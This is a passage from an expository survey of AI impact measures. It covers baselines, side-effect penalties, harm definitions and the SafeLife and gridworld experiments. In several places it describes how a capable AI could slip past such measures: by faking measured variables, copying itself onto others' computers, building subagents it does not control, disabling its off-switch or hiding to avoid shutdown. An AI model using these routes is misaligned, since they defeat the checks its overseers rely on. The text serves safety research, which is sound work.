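Each possible world $w$ then has a description $V_w$, a list of the values of all the chosen variables, with continuous values sorted into bins. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions if not billions of such variables. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's existence makes to the probability of any one description:

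$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big|$$

The AI estimates these probabilities itself before it acts, so nobody has to measure the variables. Chaotic effects mostly cancel out, since the AI can't predict them in either case. However, the designers have to leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

A toy case with three yes-or-no variables shows how the formula works: whether the air pressure in Dhaka is above its median, whether the South Pole is brighter than on a median night, and whether the Shanghai index closed higher than the day before. Suppose that with the AI off, each answer is "yes" with probability 50% and the three are independent. Each of the eight possible descriptions then has a probability of 12.5%.

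The AI's task is to make paperclips. If it runs one factory, its steel purchases raise the chance of a higher close from 50% to 51%. Four of the descriptions then have a probability of 12.75% and the other four 12.25%, so $R$ is 0.0025. If it takes over Shanghai's industry and the exchange never opens again, the third answer is always "no". Four descriptions rise to 25% and four drop to zero, so $R$ is 0.125. If it covers the planet with brightly lit factories that also change the air pressure, one description becomes certain and $R$ is 0.875. With $\mu = 10$ and some made-up task scores, the totals are:

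| Plan | $u$ | $R$ | $U = u - 10R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one factory | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.875 |
| Take over Shanghai's industry | 0.99 | 0.125 | −0.26 |
| Cover the planet with factories | 1.00 | 0.875 | −7.75 |

The AI runs one factory, as its designers wanted, but this result depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is above 360, the AI does nothing, and if $\mu$ is below about 0.73, it takes over Shanghai's industry.

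In practice nobody would know these numbers. One could start with a very large $\mu$ and lower it until the AI does something, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The AI might do nothing for a million reductions and then, at the next one, skip the useful range and behave dangerously. There may not even be a useful range, because people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and this could affect economic policy or AI development in ways the AI can predict.

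### What happens to R with billions of variables

The formula has another problem, which three variables are too few to reveal. With more variables, the probability spreads over more descriptions, and each one becomes extremely unlikely. If a plan fixes $k$ of $n$ independent fifty-fifty variables, then

$$R = 2^{-(n-k)} - 2^{-n}$$

Closing the stock exchange fixes one variable and scores 0.125 when $n$ is 3 and about one in a billion when $n$ is 30. With a billion variables, a plan that fixed a million of them would still score practically zero. Dependence between real variables reduces this effect but is unlikely to remove it.

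Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula might also work. One could add up the differences over all descriptions and halve the total. Closing the exchange then scores 0.5 however many variables there are. But if a harmless plan nudges each of a million variables from 50% to 51%, the expected number of "yes" answers rises from 500,000 to 510,000. The standard deviation is only 500, so the worlds with and without the plan are almost perfectly distinguishable and the plan scores nearly 1. Trivial influence on everything would count as worse than closing the exchange, which is much like the original problem with counting variables.

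The largest change in the probability of any single variable seems a better measure. It gives 0.01 for the nudges and 0.5 for closing the exchange, but it also gives 0.5 for covering the planet with factories.

### Whether a powerful AI could leave the variables alone

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no plan for gaining great power could avoid disturbing every one of the variables. An AI that takes over the world has to build things, use energy and change what people do, and some of this should show up somewhere. Suppose each of a billion variables has only a one-in-a-million chance of registering a takeover. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of them registers it is

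$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^9} \approx e^{-1000}$$

which is zero for all practical purposes. But an AI that searches for a plan with a low $R$ is looking for precisely the plans that none of the variables register, so the chances are not independent.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values it chose. They intend the measure to catch the AI before it gets that far. This works only if the variables cover every stage of the AI's plan and the plan can't avoid disturbing them in its early stages. An AI that begins by quietly copying itself onto other people's computers might disturb them very little.

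Some variables would also be easy to fake. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the definitions don't need to be perfect, and that the Shanghai closing numbers could simply be defined as the output along a specific wire. An AI could then shut the exchange and feed plausible numbers into the wire. Dhaka's air pressure would be much harder to control, but the AI may not need to. If a pandemic killed everyone, Io would rotate as before and the pressure in Dhaka would hardly change. Of the four variables, only the stock exchange numbers would clearly change if humans went extinct. A billion variables help only if many of them depend on things that people care about, so somebody still has to choose variables that do.

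### From physical change to abilities

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested measuring how much the AI's existence changes the expected score on each of a large set of different goals, rather than starting from physical quantities. Later researchers developed the related idea that an action has a large impact if it changes what is still possible afterwards.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

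$$\rho(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy $\pi$ and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there.

An obvious penalty is $1 - \rho(c; b)$, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state $c$ back to the baseline state $b$. But any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability averages over all the states the agent might want to reach:

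$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\ \rho(b; y) - \rho(c; y)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of states. The penalty is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because a box in a corner can never be moved out.

This only partly solves the problem with the vases. Suppose the agent can break vases but not mend them, and a state is just a list of which vases are intact. With no discount, breaking $k$ vases makes a fraction $1 - 2^{-k}$ of all states unreachable. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.999 for breaking ten, so an agent that has broken ten out of a hundred has almost no reason to spare the rest. The average also gives every state the same weight, so the orbits of the planets can still outweigh everything else unless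 the designers leave them out of the state description.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with goals. In the version by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designers give the agent its main reward $r$ and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent then maximises

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

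where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best score the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If there are ten auxiliary goals and the agent could score 1 on each after doing nothing, breaking a machine that three of them require costs $0.3\lambda$.

The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so an action that doubled all ten attainable scores would incur a penalty of $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues chose this partly to deter the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could hide in the factory, and it would then be better able to achieve almost any goal than if it had done nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this.

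The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In a small grid world, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Turner and colleagues propose that abilities are correlated, so an agent that stays able to do many random things usually stays able to do the right one. However, an agent that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown came two steps later and the formula compares the agent's options only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes over several steps instead.

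The change from physical quantities to abilities also introduced a loophole, which Armstrong found and Naiff and Goel describe. Both measures concern what the agent itself can do, so the agent can build a second machine that it doesn't control. That machine can become very powerful while the agent's own abilities hardly change. Persuading a person to do the work might have the same effect. A measure like Armstrong and Levinstein's doesn't have this loophole, because it counts a change in the air pressure in Dhaka no matter who caused it.

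### The SafeLife experiments

The early grid worlds had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. These rules produce complicated and sometimes chaotic patterns.

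The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in blue squares or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that earn nothing and are easy to wreck. Wainwright and Eckersley tested whether the agent would leave these alone without being told to. To score the damage, they ran each level with and without the agent, averaged 1,000 time steps from each run, and calculated how many green cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one average into the other. They used 100 fixed levels of each type, and their agents played each level ten times.

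Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple physical penalty, which cost the agent $\lambda$ for every cell that differed from its starting value. Some levels included "spawners", which keep producing random yellow cells. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average results included:

| Task | $\lambda$ | Task score | Green damage | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, nothing else moving | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
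| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On a still grid, the penalty reduced the damage, though the agents also got less done. Near spawners, a moderate penalty increased the disruption of yellow cells tenfold, because the agents destroyed new cells to restore the starting state. In a third task, where the agents only had to reach an exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share that reached it from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green cells.

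*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty. The paper compared this agent with two agents that had no penalty, an AUP agent with a cruder auxiliary goal, and an agent that was penalized for every changed cell.

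| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with the same learning method without a penalty | AUP's reward | Agent that paid for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Slightly higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
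| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP succeeded most clearly on the task with spawners, where the grid changes whatever the agent does. On two of the still grids, the physical penalty prevented more damage than AUP did, presumably because the agent caused almost every cell change there. Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, even though more goals had helped in the earlier grid worlds. With a large enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

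These experiments are good evidence that a penalty can make a clumsy agent less destructive. They provide little evidence about an AI that understands the measure and looks for ways around it, because none of these agents was capable enough to do that.

### Side effects in software

Researchers now mostly study side effects in AI agents built on language models, which work in browsers, email accounts and business software. Limiting all change is much more practical there, because natural processes such as weather don't alter a database and the software can log everything an agent writes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) defines each task by the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that also marks a sixth, unrelated message fails. *Task Success Is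 Not Enough* (2026) similarly counts every write outside an explicit list of authorised changes.

Many tests still don't check for changes beyond the one requested. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its scoring would pass an agent that created the requested record and then a second one. An audit of the agents' requests found that on 12 tasks, one agent's most frequent write created a script that could run arbitrary code on the server.

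The conflict between safety and usefulness found in SafeLife also appears in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where language-model agents do favours for one another that sometimes harm an absent team. In situations designed as traps, a penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of possible favours that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) modifies AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight according to how often things go wrong. *HarvestBench* (2026), which lists SafeLife among its forerunners, measures what a model will give up to avoid killing animals, so it covers one particular harm rather than change in general.

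A list of authorised changes is easy to write for five emails but much harder for an AI that runs a company. An email account's log also doesn't record what people do after they read the messages.

### Whether low impact has a simple core

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, hoped that "low impact" had a simple core. The important variables depend on human values, which are complicated, but the idea of changing as little as possible seems much simpler. If it is, an AI might learn it from a manageable amount of training, even if nobody could write down a formula for it.

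Naiff and Goel argue that impact is at least easier to specify than values. People agree about it more. Naiff and Goel point out that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, designers can be conservative and count an act as impactful if anyone thinks it is. Errors in that direction make a system less useful but no less safe. The measure can also include things that matter only indirectly. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change many things they do care about.

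Other alignment researchers have argued that "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" only sounds simple, because "undesirable" may depend on most of human values. One critic thought it might be easier to define what a given agent wants, because that at least is a natural mathematical concept. Yudkowsky himself saw the difficulty. Suppose an AI paints every car pink. Its designers want the owners to notice, but they don't want the paint to contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves. The noticing and the copying are both further effects of the finished task, and it is hard to distinguish them without asking which one people would mind.

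The measures proposed so far support the critics on this point, because each one that worked at all needed somebody to choose the variables, the states or the auxiliary goals, and that choice determined which harms the measure could detect. But the critics' argument applies mainly to small and medium-sized effects. To prevent an existential catastrophe, a measure only has to detect drastic change to the things people depend on, even if it is wrong about vases and pink cars. That probably takes far less information about values than a full account of what is desirable, though the example of the planets' orbits shows that it takes some.

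Recent theory has moved further from physical quantities. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define catastrophe through human preferences over whole trajectories. They compare the expected value of the world with the AI, $V^{\text{agent}}$, with two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is what people would get with no AI. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a very simple trajectory that has nothing to do with what people want, such as one in which every state is random. One can write the degree of catastrophe as

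$$\frac{V^{\varnothing} - V^{\text{agent}}}{V^{\varnothing} - V^{\perp}}$$

A robot that breaks a vase scores slightly above 0, while an AI that undoes everything people have done to improve the world scores about 1. The definition is useful for proving theorems, but an engineer can't apply it directly without knowing the preferences.

Limiting physical change seemed promising partly because a large change made without regard to people's preferences is usually for the worse. People have spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to need the conditions that were already there, such as oxygen in the air. But a small physical change can also destroy something that people value highly.

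## The choice of baseline

Unlike a cap on an AI's electricity use or on the speed of a robot arm, a constraint on deaths, damage or change in general needs a baseline, because these have many causes besides the AI. The previous sections mostly used a world in which the AI does nothing. Several different worlds fit that description, and the choice among them can greatly change how an optimising AI behaves.

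### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

Research on side effects mostly uses three baselines. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $s'_t$ the baseline state. At each step the AI receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is its reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. The options for $s'_t$ are:

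- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the AI began work.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be by now if the AI had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI that is on but does nothing at every step. The two can differ, because people may react to a running AI even if it does nothing.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the AI had acted as it did until a moment ago and had skipped only its latest action.

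Combining the two conveyor-belt test worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built shows what goes wrong with each baseline. Suppose a belt carries a vase and a plate of sushi. After three steps both reach the end, where the vase falls and breaks and a diner eats the sushi. A teapot stands on a table nearby. A robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. At each of its 20 steps, it loses a point for every object that is intact in the real world but gone in the baseline, or vice versa.

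If the baseline is the starting state, the robot loses no points for saving the vase, because the vase was intact at the start. But the sushi was intact then too, so if the diner eats it at step 3, the robot loses a point at each of the 17 remaining steps. To avoid this, the robot takes the plate off the belt as well. This is interference, in which an AI prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. An AI that had to keep a country as it was on launch day would have a reason to stop people from having children.

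The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the diner eats the sushi in the baseline too. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so a robot that saves it loses 17 points for doing its job. The robot scores highest by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the 50 points, and then putting the vase back to be smashed, which is called offsetting. On a larger scale, an AI that cures a disease might then kill as many people as it saved, to return the death rate to its baseline.

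Offsetting arises because the penalty applies to changes in both directions. A cap on additional deaths doesn't cause offsetting, because saving a life never counts against the cap.

With the stepwise baseline, the robot has no reason to return the vase. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off whether or not the robot acts again, so there is no further penalty. But the robot can now clear the table by putting the teapot on the belt without penalty, because the harm is delayed. Immediately after that action, the teapot is intact, as it would be if the robot had done nothing. When the teapot breaks three steps later, it would have broken even if the robot had skipped its latest action.

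Krakovna and colleagues repair this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the AI uses its model to run two futures, one from the real state and one from the baseline state, and takes no further action in either. In its simplest version the penalty is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, d\big(s_{t+k};\, s'_{t+k}\big)$$

where $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later differences less weight. Putting the teapot on the belt now costs points at once, because the teapot breaks in one future and survives in the other.

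This repair has a drawback, which Krakovna discussed in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall if the door stays open. The rollout assumes that the robot does nothing more, so the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door behind it does not cancel that penalty. If the measure penalizes changes in both directions, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it changes the future again.

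Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier effect, but people want the robot to do only the first. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest the difference is that opening the door was only a means to the task, while keeping the vase intact was its goal. If designers have a causal graph of the task, they could forbid the AI from undoing effects that follow from reaching the goal and let it undo all others. This could work for a task with a clear goal state, but many tasks, such as running a shop, don't have one.

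Another suggestion is to keep rewarding the AI as long as the task remains done, so that it never gains by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that ongoing reward gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in the late 2010s on agents in very small grids. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and had an exact model of what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ for each kind of penalty, kept the best one and averaged 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent did what its designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the bad behaviour that the grid was designed to reveal. With relative reachability (the penalty for making other states harder to reach) and a discount for slower routes, the results were:

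| Grid | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | 0 (takes the sushi) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Good | 0 (puts the vase back) | Good |
| Box near a corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

On both belts, an agent with no penalty did much better than one whose penalty used the wrong baseline. In these cases, the poorly chosen safety measure caused the harm.

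The inaction baseline avoided offsetting in one version of relative reachability, which penalised only losses and ignored how long a route takes. In that version, lifting the vase incurs no penalty because the agent can always put it back, so there is nothing to offset. But in a fourth grid, where the agent could disable its own off-switch, the agent with this penalty did so. Agents with versions that also penalised gains left the switch alone. Designers who penalise only losses to prevent offsetting may therefore bring back a reason for the agent to resist shutdown.

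These grids were built to expose particular incentives, and they show that those incentives exist. They can't show how often such behaviour would appear in a larger system, or whether the stepwise baseline fails in ways nobody thought to test.

### When another AI would have done the same

All three baselines follow a single AI. Stuart Armstrong noticed that comparisons with inaction can fail when there are two. Suppose each of two AIs would take over the whole job if the other stopped, and the job kills 1,000 people. Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of deaths, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the corresponding AI is active and 0 if it isn't. Then

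$$N(1,1) = N(1,0) = N(0,1) = 1{,}000, \qquad N(0,0) = 0$$

Each AI compares the real world with one in which it alone is inactive, and finds that $N(1,1) - N(0,1) = 0$. Both therefore stay within a limit of 100 deaths, even though 1,000 people die.

A single AI can create this situation by building a backup of itself. The stepwise baseline gives it an even easier way, because that baseline already includes anything the AI built earlier. Armstrong argued in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline.

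People can also replace the missing AI. Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote that if the start signal failed, the operators would probably try again. The world in which the AI "was never turned on" would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, and almost nothing the AI did would count as a difference from the baseline, so the baseline has to exclude later attempts.

AI companies face a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted only harm that would not otherwise have occurred. If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change nothing. OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 avoids this problem because the 2021 baseline stays the same however many rivals appear.

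Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, so that it calculates as if it were alone. This works for the two replacements, since $N(1,0) - N(0,0)$ is 1,000. It fails when causing the harm takes both AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein describe how two AIs could deflect an asteroid with a laser under such a rule. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each calculates as if the other were off and the laser would miss, so it counts its own effect as small. Two AIs could aim a laser at a city in the same way.

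It seems safer to turn off the whole group in the baseline and limit the total, $N(1,1) - N(0,0)$. Dividing the total between the AIs would weaken the limit, since 20 interchangeable AIs that together killed 1,000 people would each be assigned only 50 deaths. Someone still has to decide which AIs belong to the group.

### Staying close to the status quo

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposed a penalty against power-seeking that measures how far a plan diverges from the status quo. He defined the status quo as the course of events in which all powerful AIs, not just the one being evaluated, take no action.

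He saw that such a penalty could have the opposite effect. The AI has to predict the status quo, and people are hard to predict. If it loses points whenever events depart from its prediction, it can gain by making people behave as predicted. The penalty can therefore encourage interference even when the baseline is a forecast rather than the starting state.

Dalrymple's remedy was to give the AI's world model a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, so that it contains a wide range of possible behaviour with no probabilities attached. He gave no formula, but one can write the idea as follows. Let $h$ be the way people would behave, $H$ the set of all the possibilities in the model, and $\tau(\pi, h)$ the course of events under policy $\pi$. The AI minimises

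$$\max_{h \in H}\ d\big(\tau(\pi, h);\ \tau(0, h)\big)$$

where 0 stands for the status quo. Whatever $h$ is, it is the same in both courses of events.

Suppose an office worker will go to work tomorrow with probability 90% and stay at home with probability 10%. The AI can leave the worker alone or somehow make sure that they go. If a difference in the worker's behaviour counts as 1, the penalties are:

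| How the AI calculates the penalty | Leave the worker alone | Make the worker go |
|---|---|---|
| Compares events with one forecast, "goes to work" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Uses the same behaviour in both courses of events, with 90% and 10% probabilities | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uses the same behaviour in both, and takes the worst case | 0 | 1 |

With a single forecast, coercion gets the lower penalty, but using the same behaviour on both sides of the comparison is enough to reverse this. Knightian uncertainty then makes the penalty for coercion high even when the AI is nearly certain what the worker will do. If the forecast were 99.99% certain, the penalty would be 0.0001 using probabilities, but 1 using the worst case.

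Dalrymple wrote in the comments that the penalty and the uncertainty together would steer the AI away from plans that involve propagandising to people. He thought the remaining danger was misuse, in which someone removes the uncertainty and adds a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language.

Wei Dai then asked how the AI could avoid interfering and still achieve its goals. An AI that supplies clean water has countless small effects on people's lives, and Dai could not see how the rule would permit those effects and still forbid propaganda. If the model allows any human reaction, then in the worst case a glass of clean water and a lie each change a person's life completely. The formula gives both plans the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. To avoid this, the modellers would have to limit how strongly people in the model can react to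 each kind of influence, which requires some of the psychology that the uncertainty was supposed to replace.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis relies less on baselines, because davidad would have scored the AI on only its own counterfactual effects for an initial period, and afterwards on everything that happens. If one person attacked another, the AI's score would fall only if the attack came after the initial period. From then on, the AI would not need a baseline, but it would need enough control to stop people from attacking each other.

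### Totals and individuals

Even with an agreed baseline, there are several ways to subtract it. The constraint on deaths ran the same outside events $\omega$, such as the weather, in both worlds and compared the totals. But the weather is chaotic, so any action by the AI will eventually change which storms and accidents happen. In the extreme case, the two worlds end up sharing only their averages. If the number of deaths in each has a standard deviation of 7,900, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about

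$$\sqrt{2} \times 7{,}900 \approx 11{,}000$$

and a harmless AI would exceed a limit of 100 extra deaths about half the time.

Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances instead of comparing two particular histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. A harmless AI then has an expected difference of zero.

Averages can hide harm, however. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) demonstrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 200 of every 1,000 patients die, but doctors prefer the mild one. All 200 patients who die under the mild treatment would have died anyway, whereas about 100 of those killed by the harsh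 treatment would have recovered without it.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action $a$ by comparing it with a default action $\bar a$:

$$h(a, x, y) = \int P\big(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y\big)\, \max\big\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\big\}\, dy^*$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is what actually happened, $y^*$ is what would have happened under the default, and $U$ is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum with 0 keeps benefits from cancelling harms. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the mild treatment and 0.1 for the harsh one. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so both treatments have a net value of 0.3.

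Richens and colleagues then subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility that the AI maximises, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the AI more reluctant to cause harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also prove, under fairly mild conditions, that no objective based only on actual outcomes can replace $h$. For any such objective, some change in the environment would make the AI's best policy cause needless harm, even if the AI retrains.

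The drawback is that $h$ depends on facts that no trial can reveal. In a trial, both treatments result in 200 deaths per 1,000 patients. Telling them apart requires a causal model of who would have recovered, though data can put an upper bound on the harm.

The formula has a worse problem when applied to a whole society. About 1.2 million people die in road accidents every year. If an AI delays everyone's journey by a few seconds, roughly as many people will die, but they will mostly be different people. Counting everyone who dies but would otherwise have lived means counting more than a million people as harmed, even though nobody could have known who they would be and nobody's journey became more dangerous.

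A compromise is to add up the increases in each person's own probability of death:

$$\sum_i \max\big\{0,\ P_i(\pi) - P_i(0)\big\}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that person $i$ dies. The three methods compare as follows:

| Case | Change in expected total deaths | People who die but would have lived | Sum of increases in individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1,000 known people and save 1,000 others | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
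| Poison the water and kill 1,000 people at random | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Give 1,000 patients the harsh treatment | −300 | 100 | 0 |
| Delay every journey by a few seconds | 0 | More than a million | 0 |

The sum of individual risks seems the best of the three for a worldwide limit. It gives no credit for saving one person by killing another, and it is zero when a plan only changes who has accidents. It misses the harm of the harsh treatment, but the patients who bear that risk also get the larger benefit. Like any measure of foreseeable change, it rewards an AI for not finding out whom a plan will hurt.

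### Harm that would have happened anyway

All three methods give zero when an AI kills people who would have died without it, a situation philosophers call pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel base. Rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died without the bombing, so a simple comparison shows no harm, even though the drone killed them.

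Beckers and colleagues use a more refined definition of cause. To test whether the bombing caused the deaths, one removes the bombing and may hold other facts as they actually were. In fact the rebels never attacked. With that fact held fixed and the bombing removed, the refugees live, so the bombing was a cause. An event then harms someone if it causes an outcome $o$ in place of a better outcome $o'$, and $o$ is also worse than a default level $d$:

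$$u(o) < u(o') \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < d$$

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by a different method. They let an analyst leave out some causal paths, in this case the path by which the bombing prevented the rebels' attack. But the analyst has to decide which paths to leave out. Suppose a thief steals $1 from Bob, and this stops a second thief from stealing $2. In another case, somebody shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have identical causal diagrams, but many people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that "harm" covers two questions, one about an action's direct effect and one about its total effect. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who can choose the paths freely can tailor the answer.

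A limit on deaths can avoid much of this dispute if it covers the whole trajectory. If the rebels would have attacked an hour after the drone, then for that hour the running total of deaths exceeds the baseline total by the camp's whole population. A constraint on the largest difference over time counts all of these deaths without a theory of causation. It is also conservative, since a painkiller that shortens a dying patient's life by an hour would count as a full death. The method works only if the deaths would have happened later in the baseline. When two AIs stand ready to replace each other at the same moment, the running totals never differ, so the group limit is still necessary.

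### Failure to help

If doing nothing is the baseline, then doing nothing never counts as harm. That verdict is often right. Beckers and colleagues give the example of Batman, who considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him.

The verdict changes if Robin is Batman's caddie and has received new clubs at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues represent this with a higher default $d$. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has suffered harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor and a passer-by who each neglect a patient, giving the doctor a default of treating the patient and the passer-by a default of doing nothing.

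The cases in each pair can involve exactly the same physical events but differ in what one person owes another. A constraint that covers failures to help therefore has to include a judgement about duties, whether as a default action or a default level of wellbeing.

Each account also has awkward cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the standard treatment is the default action, the doctor counts as having caused no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the prescription should be compared with no treatment in this case.

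Critics of the account given by Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample. A soldier is drowning while an officer watches. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded. The account therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not actually have saved him.

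These puzzles matter less for existential safety than for a court, because designers can require the AI to satisfy all of several definitions at once. The choice of default is harder to avoid when people already depend on the AI.

### Doing nothing in a hospital

Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is not always safe. If an AI driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. A baseline that includes a crash is also very permissive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment results in an accident, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as no damage relative to the baseline.

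The sample specification in Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA bounds harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", so it could have the same problem. The thesis names balancing an electricity grid as a possible use. An AI that balances a grid adjusts supply continually, and a sudden stop could cause a blackout.

Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals, 10,000 patients die each year, and the constraint allows the AI at most 100 more deaths than the baseline. The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on what "doing nothing" means:

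| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Deaths per year in the baseline | Extra deaths the limit allows above today's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops without warning | 50,000 | 40,100 |
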